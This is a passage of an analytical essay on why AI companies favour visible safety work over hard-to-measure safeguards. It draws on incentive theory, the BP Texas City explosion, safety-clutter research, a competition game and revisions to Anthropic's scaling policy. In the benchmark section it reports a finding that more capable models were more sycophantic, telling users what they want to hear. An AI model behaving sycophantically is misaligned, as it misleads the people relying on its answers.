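Security against theft is very hard to measure by results. In the earlier example, the chance of a damaging theft was 0.5% a year. A security team that halved this would raise the chance of a decade without such a theft from 95.1% to 97.5%, so the employer could learn almost nothing about the team's quality from ten years without one. The filter team, by contrast, can run thousands of test attacks and report a failure rate the next day.

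Competition between the tasks gives the employer a reason to hold back the reward for filter work too. If the employer can measure that work perfectly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula becomes, in this example,

b₁ = B₁ − k·(B₂ − b₂)

The term in brackets is the amount by which the reward for security falls short of its value. If a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the company, the best reward for filter work is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Compared with a reward of 1, this doubles the effort on security and reduces the effort on the filter by less than a third. A company that pays the full value of filter work because it can measure that work is making a mistake even by its own standards.

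### Remedies, and where the model fails

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a worker with two tasks, where every hour spent on one is an hour lost to the other and the employer cannot measure the more important one. They prove that a fixed wage is best if that task is essential and people will do some work without a bonus. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders extra for finishing a renovation on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder with a deadline bonus would rush the parts of the job that the contract doesn't measure. By the same reasoning, an AI company might do better not to tie its safety staff's pay to benchmark scores.

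The employer can also split the work between two people. In the model, one should do the easily measured tasks for strong rewards, and the other should do the hard-to-measure tasks for weaker rewards. A security engineer who has no filter to improve cannot neglect security to work on one. However, an executive still has to divide money and staff between the two teams, and so faces the same choice between easily measured and hard-to-measure work on a larger scale. Holmstrom and Milgrom also warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can split tasks.

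If neither approach works, the employer can forbid the competing activity. For example, a company could bar engineers from launch work until they complete a security review. This would protect time for the review but would not ensure that they did it well.

The economic model is least reliable when staff care about safety for its own sake. Someone who took a security job out of fear of what a thief might do with the AI model may need no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this, since they find that the best contract needs no incentive pay if worker and employer want exactly the same thing. In the example, suppose the engineer personally values each unit of security work at 0.4, on top of the reward of 0.6. The two tasks are then equally attractive when filter work pays 1, and the engineer puts 0.67 into each. Staff with this motivation could remove much of the distortion in their own work,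 but they still need equipment and staff from managers who may have different motives.

Work on one task can also make the other easier, in which case k is negative. A logging system, for instance, could help a company detect both misuse and theft. With k = −0.5 and rewards of 1 and 0.6, effort rises to 1.73 on the filter and 1.47 on security, and raising the reward for either task increases effort on both. The argument therefore depends on whether visible and decisive work compete for effort within a particular company.

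A more basic assumption is that the employer wants both tasks done. Much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders, so a company may value weight security less than the public does. If so, it rewards that work weakly because it cares less about it, and better measurement would not fix that. One can also treat the whole company as the worker, with customers, investors, regulators and the publishers of scorecards as its employers. They also reward what they can see, and they can't put the company on a fixed wage.

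The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from ordinary business. In the electronics industry, for example, how hard it was to measure individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent agents. This supports the general idea that measurement shapes incentives, but managing a sales force is very different from preventing a catastrophe.

### The Texas City refinery

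The best industrial case is the explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how workers restarting a processing unit pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. A faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it safely. The vapour cloud caught fire, probably from an idling pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around nearby trailers and injured 180 other people.

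BP then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker and usually known as the Baker Panel. The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and other failures that can cause a fire or explosion. The two need different safeguards, such as handrails for personal safety and working pressure valves for process safety, so success in one is poor evidence about the other.

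In BP's bonus scheme at Texas City, cost accounted for 50% of the bonus and safety for 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the scheme's only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which excluded deaths. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a visiting executive that this rate was the "best ever". Three workers died at the site that year, and BP still increased the site's bonuses.

Measures of process safety were getting worse. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, incidents in which hazardous material escaped rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In 2002, the refinery had completed 95% of the actions required by its process safety reviews. By 2004, that share had fallen to 79%, below the target of 90%. BP had removed this measure from the bonus formula in 2003, and the refinery's process safety manager said that completion had fallen since then.

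This is close to what the two-task model predicts, since effort fell after the reward disappeared. But it is one change at one refinery, which had many other problems. Maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999. BP sought a 25% budget cut in 1999 and another for 2005, although the refinery's manager got part of the second reversed. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Staff may have left safety actions unfinished because they lacked time or money, regardless of what the bonus formula rewarded.

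Measurement error also cannot explain why BP stopped basing pay on the completion rate, a usable measure of process safety work, because anyone could count completed actions. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model explains why an employer might attach a weak reward to a noisy measure, but not why it would ignore a fairly clear one.

BP's executives also treated the injury rate as evidence about safety as a whole, a mistake the employer in the model doesn't make, because the employer knows that the measured task is only part of the job. The Baker Panel said this "created a false sense of confidence". One senior safety executive told investigators that BP's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved, which made the injury rate worse than useless as a guide to the risk of explosions.

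Consultants surveyed 1,080 employees of BP's Texas City refinery in late 2004 and reported an exceptional fear of catastrophic accidents. Workers thought their managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about disasters. The refinery's manager accepted the findings, but on 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion there, he told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored* reports that on the day of the explosion, contractors had just returned from a lunch celebrating their low injury rate.

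At the refinery, BP also preferred controls that rank low in the hierarchy workplace safety specialists use. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but BP chose a cheaper option. In 2004 the refinery's managers presented a plan to save capital by relying where possible on "more people-dependent and operational controls" instead of new hardware, and acknowledged that this would leave less room for human error. A programme for observing workers' behaviour produced 48,000 safety observations that year, but these did not usually cover equipment or management's decisions.

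The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blames years of cost-cutting for leaving the refinery vulnerable, but the Baker Panel could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety money to save costs. The panel reviewed all five of BP's US refineries and was not asked to find the cause of the explosion. Both investigations agree that BP misread its injury rates. Most likely, budget cuts did much of the physical damage and the injury rate helped BP's leaders overlook it.

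Regulators made a similar error. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration concentrated on inspecting sites with high injury rates and carried out few thorough inspections of process safety. After the explosion, it found 301 violations of its most serious class at the refinery and fined BP $21 million. The industry was also slow to learn. EHS Today reports that on the day the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, company officials were praising its workers for their low injury rate.

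The Baker Panel recommended that BP track two kinds of process safety measure. Leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, show whether people are doing the necessary work. Lagging indicators, such as leaks and near misses, show where protection has already failed. Both kinds of problem are common enough to count, so a company can learn that its risk has risen before an explosion happens. An AI company could similarly count unguarded copies of its weights, or security problems left unfixed past their deadline. These counts would be a less certain guide to risk than a refinery's leaks, because engineers have long experience of how leaks lead to fires and nobody has comparable experience of how powerful models get stolen. Texas City also shows that collecting such numbers achieves little if managers neither reward improvement nor act on the results.

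### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

AI companies often support safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores on these benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general ability. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

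They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores into a capability score, the single weighted total that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

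| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33.2% |
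| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the first five benchmarks in the table are hard to distinguish from ordinary capability tests. QuALITY and GPQA are included because researchers use them to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but a model can score well on either just by being good at answering questions.

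A company can therefore improve several of its safety scores by training a larger model, which it probably wants to do anyway. This is a worse problem than the engineer's choice between two safeguards, because the reward for visible safety work can go to work that has nothing to do with safety. By contrast, more capable models were more sycophantic, meaning they were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ordinary development made this problem worse, so fixing it would have required separate work.

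A benchmark's creators cannot prevent its misuse by explaining how to use it. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions, where a biased model may fall back on stereotypes, and clear ones that serve as a comparison. Scores on the clear questions correlated 76.8% with capability. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting those scores as a measure of safety.

A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that gives fewer false answers about medicines is safer for patients, even if the improvement came entirely from its size. The high correlation is a reason to doubt only that the company did something for safety beyond making the model more capable. Ren and colleagues point out that a benchmark with a low correlation is not necessarily good, because it can be unrelated to safety as well.

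The choice of models probably raised the correlations. The sample ranged from a model with only half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024. Across such a wide range, larger models will score higher on almost any test that requires understanding the question. The correlations could be much weaker among leading models of similar ability, which are the ones customers and regulators most need to compare.

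All of those models are now old, so the figures are best read as a snapshot of 2024. More recently, FAR.AI's 2026 ranking found a hundredfold gap between the safeguards on frontier models. That gap would probably not exist if resistance to attack simply followed capability, which suggests that some safety metrics do capture safety effort separate from capability.

### What company researchers publish

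Published research is another indication of where effort goes. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that safety and reliability made up 16% of AI companies' papers and 12% of academic ones, after weighting each paper by each group's share of its authorship. Taken at face value, these figures count against the idea that companies neglect safety research.

Safety's share of published research also depends on what companies choose not to publish. Suppose a company's researchers write 100 papers, 12 of them about safety. If the company keeps 25 of the others secret, safety rises from 12% to 16% of its published work without anyone doing more safety research. Companies have an obvious motive to withhold papers that would help competitors build better models.

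*Real-World Gaps* credits applied alignment research, which aims to make models behave as people want, with helping to bring Anthropic's and OpenAI's research and products to prominence. Such work can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Company researchers also increasingly treat bias as a personality trait they can address before release, and less as a statistical problem that appears when people use the model. A developer can test a model's personality in-house, but it would need a bank's records and some time to find out whether the bank's use of the model treats loan applicants fairly. Judged by citations, ethics and bias had a far larger place in academic research than in company research.

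Paper counts capture very little of the work on the most decisive controls. An engineer who finds and deletes an unguarded copy of a model's weights may have removed a large risk, but has nothing to publish. A company that puts its best people on security could appear to do less safety research than its competitors.

Publication records are more useful for harms that researchers can discuss openly. *Brainrot* (2026) examines which safety topics companies and AI conferences prioritised between 2022 and 2025. Discrimination and hate speech were among the main concerns from the start. *Brainrot* argues that the field has overlooked addiction and deskilling (the loss of people's abilities as they rely on AI).

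Safety effort probably goes to visible harms partly because they are easier to measure. A researcher can test for hate speech by giving a model thousands of prompts and counting the offensive answers. Testing for deskilling means following people for months, taking the model away, and comparing their work with that of people who never had it. Companies also earn money when people use their products heavily, so they have less reason to look for addiction even where they could measure it. A trial that the company paid for but did not control would deal with both problems, but it would let outsiders publish a result the company might not like.

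## How safety work comes to serve as proof for outsiders

Customers, investors and regulators can rarely see whether an organisation's operations are safe, but they can more easily check whether it has a safety department, a written policy and completed forms. This gives organisations a reason to have these things even if they do little to protect the people at risk.

### Formal structure and daily work

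Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that modern organisations often adopt departments, programmes and written procedures because society has come to regard them as proper. These formal structures bring legitimacy, which attracts money and protects against blame, whether or not they improve the work. The usual explanation had been that they help managers coordinate complicated work, but researchers kept finding organisations where staff broke the rules, nobody carried out decisions, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything.

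Safety was one of their examples. A company with No Smoking signs can defend itself against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them, while a company without signs risks having the state close its building. Nobody can say exactly what a safety department produces, so accountants value it at what similar services cost elsewhere.

General rules adopted to satisfy outsiders can be hard to apply to specific work. Following every rule could halt the work, but an organisation that openly rejected the rules would lose legitimacy. Organisations often respond by decoupling, which means letting daily practice diverge from formal policy. Managers delegate to professionals and avoid looking too closely. They define goals by activity, so a hospital's goal becomes treating patients rather than curing them. Inspection becomes a formality, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good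 faith. Outsiders often go along with this. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees, for instance, tend to accept credentials at face value.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling most where results are hard to judge. Buyers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has taught its graduates badly. By the same reasoning, an AI company should have less room for decoupling in its filters, which any customer can attack, than in the security of its model weights. Meyer and Rowan offered a theory and suggested ways to test it but measured nothing themselves, so their work makes the pattern plausible without establishing how common it is.

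### Ignored policies and ineffective ones

A policy can fail because people ignore it, or because following it does not achieve its purpose. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* calls the first policy–practice decoupling and the second means–ends decoupling, and argues that the second has become the more common and damaging of the two.

*Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of both kinds of decoupling from the Australian construction industry. In an example of policy–practice decoupling, one contractor described workers who clicked "yes" all the way through a safety checklist when some of the controls on it were missing from the site. Another described a company that still required a journey management form even though trackers always showed where its vehicles were. This is means–ends decoupling, because staff could complete every form perfectly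 without making anyone safer.

Under closer monitoring, organisations can start to implement policies they had adopted for show and still miss the goal. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a research review by Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), describes this pattern. One of its examples is a research consortium whose partners put substantial resources into a joint project that failed anyway. This is a weak example, since research projects also fail for ordinary reasons. The journey form is clearer because one can see why completing it achieves nothing.

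When xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised, an auditor could have found the gap by comparing the promise with the release. But a company that faithfully reported its score on a safety benchmark that mostly measures capability would pass the same audit. *From Smoke and Mirrors* warns that when nobody knows whether an activity works, monitoring it tends to make organisations more complicated, lead to constant reform and divert resources from the main goal.

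### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) applies similar ideas to workplace safety. Safety work is what people do in the name of safety, such as writing risk assessments and holding briefings. The safety of work is whether the operation avoids hurting people. Because the safety of work is extremely hard to demonstrate, organisations offer evidence of safety work instead.

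Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds, according to its purpose:

- **Social safety** affirms that people value safety. Many companies open meetings with a "safety moment", a short talk on the subject.
- **Demonstrated safety** convinces outsiders. A builder may write a method statement, which describes how to do a risky job, mainly because an inspector will ask for it.
- **Administrative safety** establishes rules and keeps the management system running, for example by updating documents and compiling injury statistics.
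- **Physical safety** changes the workplace itself, for example by putting a guard on a machine.

One safety activity can have several purposes. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) gave the example of the "Take 5", a brief check for hazards before starting a task. A worker may do the check to avoid getting hurt, but writes it down so that the company can show it to somebody else later. Provan and Rae also partly defended the safety moment, five minutes given to safety before a meeting. Nobody they had met could explain how it prevents injuries, but it lets people put safety first before they have to trade it against other things.

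Social, demonstrated and administrative work can take time away from physical safety. One contractor told Lim and colleagues about taking four safety staff off a building site to deal with paperwork, and losing their influence on the workers there. Another spent perhaps 70% of some weeks on administration.

To look for the same effect directly, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and an embedded researcher observed for more than 240 hours. The professionals did mostly administrative, demonstrated and social work, and the study found an absence of work aimed at reducing risks to workers. Many could not say what particular tasks were for. They found it difficult to get physical changes made in their organisations, and line managers' goals took priority over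 their advice.

The group is small, and the researchers sorted its work into categories that two of them had devised. The group also includes only safety professionals. Engineers and site managers make many of the physical changes in a workplace, so an organisation could be improving its equipment while its safety staff fill in forms. The finding about authority is harder to dismiss, since people who cannot change the equipment will spend their time on documents.

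Documents can also weaken physical safety by removing the pressure to provide it. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) uses the term "enabling device" for a document that allows work to begin. For example, if a contract forbids a builder to start digging without a risk plan, digging can start once the plan exists, even if nobody has dealt with the risks in it. People may also feel that they have solved a problem by writing it down. Hutchinson and colleagues present this as theory and do not show how often it happens.

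Regulators reinforce the emphasis on documents, often because they have little choice. Conditions on a site can change from one day to the next, and crews can be hard to observe unannounced. Provan and Rae describe roadside crews so hard to find that even their own company has to phone the supervisor, who then knows that a visitor is coming. An inspector can check the crew's paperwork at any time. *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, a Norwegian case study by Bjelle and Sydnes, found that companies managed safety largely through practical experience, with little formality, while auditors concentrated on formal documents. Such a company could improve its audit results without changing anything its workers do.

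### How safety clutter builds up

Safety clutter is the accumulation of procedures, documents, roles and activities that people maintain in the name of safety but that do not make operations safer. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, June 2026) explains three mechanisms that earlier research had identified.

Duplication means doing several things that serve the same function. A supervisor told Raheemy and colleagues that one crew had been warned about heat in three meetings on the same day, for the same task. Over-generalisation applies a rule where the risk is absent, as when office staff must follow procedures written for dangerous fieldwork. Over-specification adds needless detail, as in a 26-page method statement Provan once found for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop.

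In the podcast episode *What is safety clutter?*, Rae argues that if two activities perform the same function, at least one must be unnecessary. That is true of two identical forms but not of two safeguards that fail independently. A company that removed every apparent duplicate could dismantle its defence in depth.

Clutter accumulates because adding a safety activity is easier than removing one. An accident gives everybody a reason to add a rule, and managers can point to the rule as their response. People seldom have a reason to ask which rules to drop. If a useless form takes 40 workers five minutes a day, it uses more than 700 hours over 220 working days, but no single worker loses enough time to object. A manager who abolishes the form gets little thanks, and may have to explain the decision after the next accident even if the form could not have prevented it. A regulator told Lim and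 colleagues that some companies keep outdated procedures for this reason.

The result can be a collection of documents that hardly anyone reads. Carl Horsley, an intensive care doctor, described an example in the safety magazine HindSight (2017). Horsley's organisation had 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines. Of these, 28% were out of date, and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, counting visits by the people who wrote them. Horsley thought that staff often wrote the documents to satisfy external agencies, and that after an incident the documents let the organisation answer, "yes, we had a policy for that".

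In a recent study of construction, Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people from contractors, clients, regulators, unions, an employers' association and a consultancy. Many blamed the clutter on fear of legal liability and the conflicting demands of clients. One contractor had faced nine audits in 20 days. Another participant said method statements were so long that nobody read them, so companies added a separate hazard card. Construction companies helped fund the research and would benefit from less paperwork, but union representatives and regulators made many of the same complaints.

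Raheemy and colleagues held three discussions of about seven hours each with a panel of 29 construction safety experts, and one researcher spent about 200 hours shadowing crews at 11 American sites, with 26 participants. They concluded that clutter is usually only part of an activity. For example, a near-miss reporting system may be valuable even though people have to enter the same information twice. They call such duplication conditional clutter, because better design could fix it. Pure clutter rests on a false assumption or has outlived its purpose. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) gives the example of treating the overall injury rate as a reliable guide to the risk of serious injuries, much as BP's managers did at Texas City.

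Both studies depend heavily on what people in the industry consider useless. Workers know how long a form takes, but they cannot see an accident that a tedious check prevented. Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries, and Lim and colleagues note that nobody has tested the effects of removing clutter. The evidence that clutter wastes time is therefore much stronger than the evidence that removing it would save lives.

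### Plans for disasters nobody could manage

Some safety plans have no real chance of working but reassure the organisation and the public that somebody is in control. The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable*, calls them fantasy documents. His examples include the plans oil companies had for cleaning up spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, before the Exxon Valdez tanker disaster.

In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon disaster began spilling oil into the Gulf of Mexico, Grist (2010) interviewed Clarke about BP's apparent lack of preparation for such an event. BP did have a 582-page regional spill plan. AP found that the plan, dated 2009, named as a wildlife expert a professor who had died in 2005. The plan also listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals among the region's sensitive wildlife, though none of them live near the Gulf. The campaign group PEER reported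 that the web address given for an emergency equipment supplier belonged to a Japanese home shopping site.

These mistakes suggest that nobody had read the plan carefully, but correcting them would have done little to clean up a spill. PEER's more serious complaint was that BP had included no information about tracking underwater plumes from a deepwater blowout. A plan can have every name and telephone number right and still be a fantasy if it relies on equipment or knowledge that nobody has, while a careless plan for a small harbour spill might work well enough.

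Most AI companies' frameworks offer little more than research plans for loss of control. These plans provide little protection, but they do not hide that the problem is unsolved. They would become fantasy documents if a company presented the research as a working safeguard.

### Reading an AI company's safety documents

Rae and Provan's categories come from workplaces with physical hazards, so applying them to AI takes some interpretation. The closest equivalent of their "physical safety" is a change to the model, to the software around it or to the protection of its weights. One way to classify a passage in a framework or system card (a company's report on a model's tests and limits) is to ask what would change if it were deleted.

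| Typical passage | Main purpose | What deleting it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the company takes severe risks seriously | Social | Staff and readers lose some reassurance |
| Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Demonstrated | Outsiders lose evidence, but the model stays the same |
| Description of a filter already in use | Demonstrated | Outsiders know less, but the filter keeps working |
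| Procedure for approving a release | Administrative | Staff could skip a step more easily |
| Threshold that requires stronger safeguards | Administrative | The company could proceed without them and break no promise |

A document makes the system safer only if it leads someone to do something they would not otherwise have done.

Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological content are a possible example. The threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy may well have contributed to Anthropic adding them to its product, though it might have built them anyway.

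A system card could instead become an enabling device in Hutchinson and colleagues' sense. If a launch cannot go ahead without one, a team under pressure may concentrate on finishing the card and describe a worrying result rather than act on it. Whether this happens depends on who reads the results before the launch and whether that person can delay it.

### When "theatre" is a fair description

Compliance theatre is activity that shows conformity with a rule without reducing the harm the rule addresses. It is easier to allege than to prove. Provan and Rae accept that some safety work makes an important difference, but they find it very difficult to point to a particular risk assessment and show that it changed anything. It is also difficult to show that an assessment changed nothing, especially when the harm is a rare catastrophe. If an evaluation has never stopped a model's release, the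 evaluation might be useless, or every model so far might have been safe enough to pass.

Safety work can serve as proof for outsiders without any intent to deceive. Meyer and Rowan describe the confidence that people place in formal structures as "in no way fraudulent", and staff who believe in the structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Rae and Provan call safety work primarily a performance, but add that organisations may need it to make sense of an uncertain world. Without it, organisations could not persuade others that they were doing enough, and so could not carry on their business.

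Some critics find Rae and Provan's four categories too narrow because they leave out ethics and helping people deal with risk. The criticism has some merit. A conversation that gives a junior engineer the confidence to report an unguarded copy of a model's weights doesn't change any equipment or satisfy an auditor, but it could prevent a theft. Calling it "social" safety would group it with the safety moment. In their talk to inspectors, Provan and Rae used a broader account of what protects workers, including nearby colleagues who can challenge or rescue them. On that account, the conversation clearly contributes to the safety of work, and the criticism applies mainly to the labels.

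Demonstrating safety is also useful because outsiders cannot check what nobody has written down. They could catch xAI's omission of results for Grok 4 only because the company had promised those results in writing. AP and PEER could find the errors in BP's spill plan because BP had put it on paper, though they published their findings only after the spill had begun. Written evidence helps most when critics can read it in time and somebody has the power to act on what they find.

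A document has some value as a safety control, even if it reads like publicity, when a bad result could change a decision or an outsider could use the document to catch a broken promise. If neither is possible, "theatre" is probably a fair description. This test is more practical than asking whether the document is sincere. For documents in between, Raheemy and colleagues suggest removing the wasteful features first and then judging the value of what remains. Shortening a repetitive evaluation report would save an AI company's staff some work, but abolishing it might remove outsiders' only means of checking the company's claims.

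## How competition weakens the most expensive commitments

A company may skip a safety control it wants because a rival skips it. This is most likely when the control delays a release, since a company that holds back a model for six months can lose customers, investors and researchers to a competitor that does not wait.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, must each decide whether to adopt a control that would delay their next model. The payoffs below are invented and cover everything the companies care about, including safety. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

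| | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B adopts the control, A gets 3 by adopting it too and 4 by skipping it. If B skips it, A gets 0 by adopting and 1 by skipping. So A does better by skipping the control no matter what B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both adopted.

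Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that skips the control. Skipping is then worth 2 if the rival adopts and −1 if the rival skips, while adopting is still worth 3 and 0. Adopting is now better in both cases, so both companies adopt. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect if the regulator caught every company that skipped. But if it catches fewer than half of them, the average penalty for skipping falls below 1, and both companies go back to skipping. This is a problem for weight security, because outsiders can hardly see whether a company has it.

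Companies that face the same choice repeatedly may not need a regulator. Suppose two companies each adopt the control for as long as the other does, and stop for good if the other ever skips it. A company that skips it then gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so adopting is the better choice if the company values each round at least a third as much as the one before. The threat of retaliation may not work if one early lead could decide the race, because there would be no later round in which to retaliate.

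A company can also promise to adopt the control only if its rival does. It then gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival skips it, and the rival has a good reason to adopt because it would get 3 instead of 1. This works only if each company can check what the other has done.

### Which controls fit the game

A pause fits the game best, because its main drawback is lost time. Securing model weights against states also fits, because it reduces productivity so much. So does a months-long trial that must finish before a launch.

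A company that lacks an internal auditor cannot plausibly blame its competitors. The auditor costs a salary, but engineers can keep working during the audit, so a company barely falls behind if it hires one and its competitors don't. The same is true of an anonymous channel for reporting safety problems, or a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators.

Competition can explain only part of the overall pattern. Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between companies and their peer ceiling in governance, where many of the missing controls would not cause any delay.

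Some controls fall between the easiest and the most burdensome. A filter uses computing power and annoys customers when it blocks harmless requests, but Anthropic found that it could accept these drawbacks without its competitors doing the same. Giving a reviewer the power to block a release places little burden on a company until the reviewer first uses it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how an expensive promise can weaken as the time to keep it approaches. The first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI.

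Anthropic's 2023 policy contained an escape clause in a footnote. It covered only the gravest situations, such as a malicious developer advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was probably imminent unless someone intervened. The second version of the policy widened the clause considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, and it said it would then press the US government to act. The promise now depended on what competitors did, although many readers still took it as absolute. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

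The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records other changes along the way.

| Version | Effective date | Selected changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a general case that a model is well short of a threshold; allowed six months between full assessments instead of three |
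| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added thresholds for weapons and AI research; dropped a promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy |

Not all of these changes weakened the policy. Anthropic said that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over better ones.

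The change to insider security is harder to judge, because Anthropic made it the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It argued that the weapons threat at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's later rewrite of the policy, gives a more practical reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He recalls that some people thought the standard covered technical staff with authorised access to the weights, which would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic may have corrected a standard that never made sense, lowered one it was about to miss, or both.

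### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic justified version 3.0 with an argument much like the two-company game. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

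It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote of the second list, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Expected of Anthropic at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
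| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public Roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

The Risk Reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if those models pose significant extra risk, and Anthropic must explain in the reports why it decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading AI company that did this in a structured way.

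Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

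These are conditional promises of the kind that can work in the game, and they have the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether the conditions apply. When nobody can tell what competitors are doing, the default determines which safeguards apply, and Williams and Freund point out that this default has reversed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if others do better or if it has a clear lead.

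Anthropic still plans to work on security against states, by funding "moonshot" research into protecting its model weights from the best-resourced attackers. But it could launch a model even if that research failed, whereas failing to meet a required level of security would block the launch.

One Roadmap goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders who find them. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports completing this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. This suggests that a non-binding goal can lead a company to do the work, but this goal concerned filters against biological weapons, which were already Anthropic's most developed safeguard.

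### Clauses at other companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also tied their promises to what competitors do.

| Company | First framework | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No further development of a model whose risk remains "Critical" after safeguards (2023) | Halt at Critical until it has specified suitable safeguards; may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (2025) |
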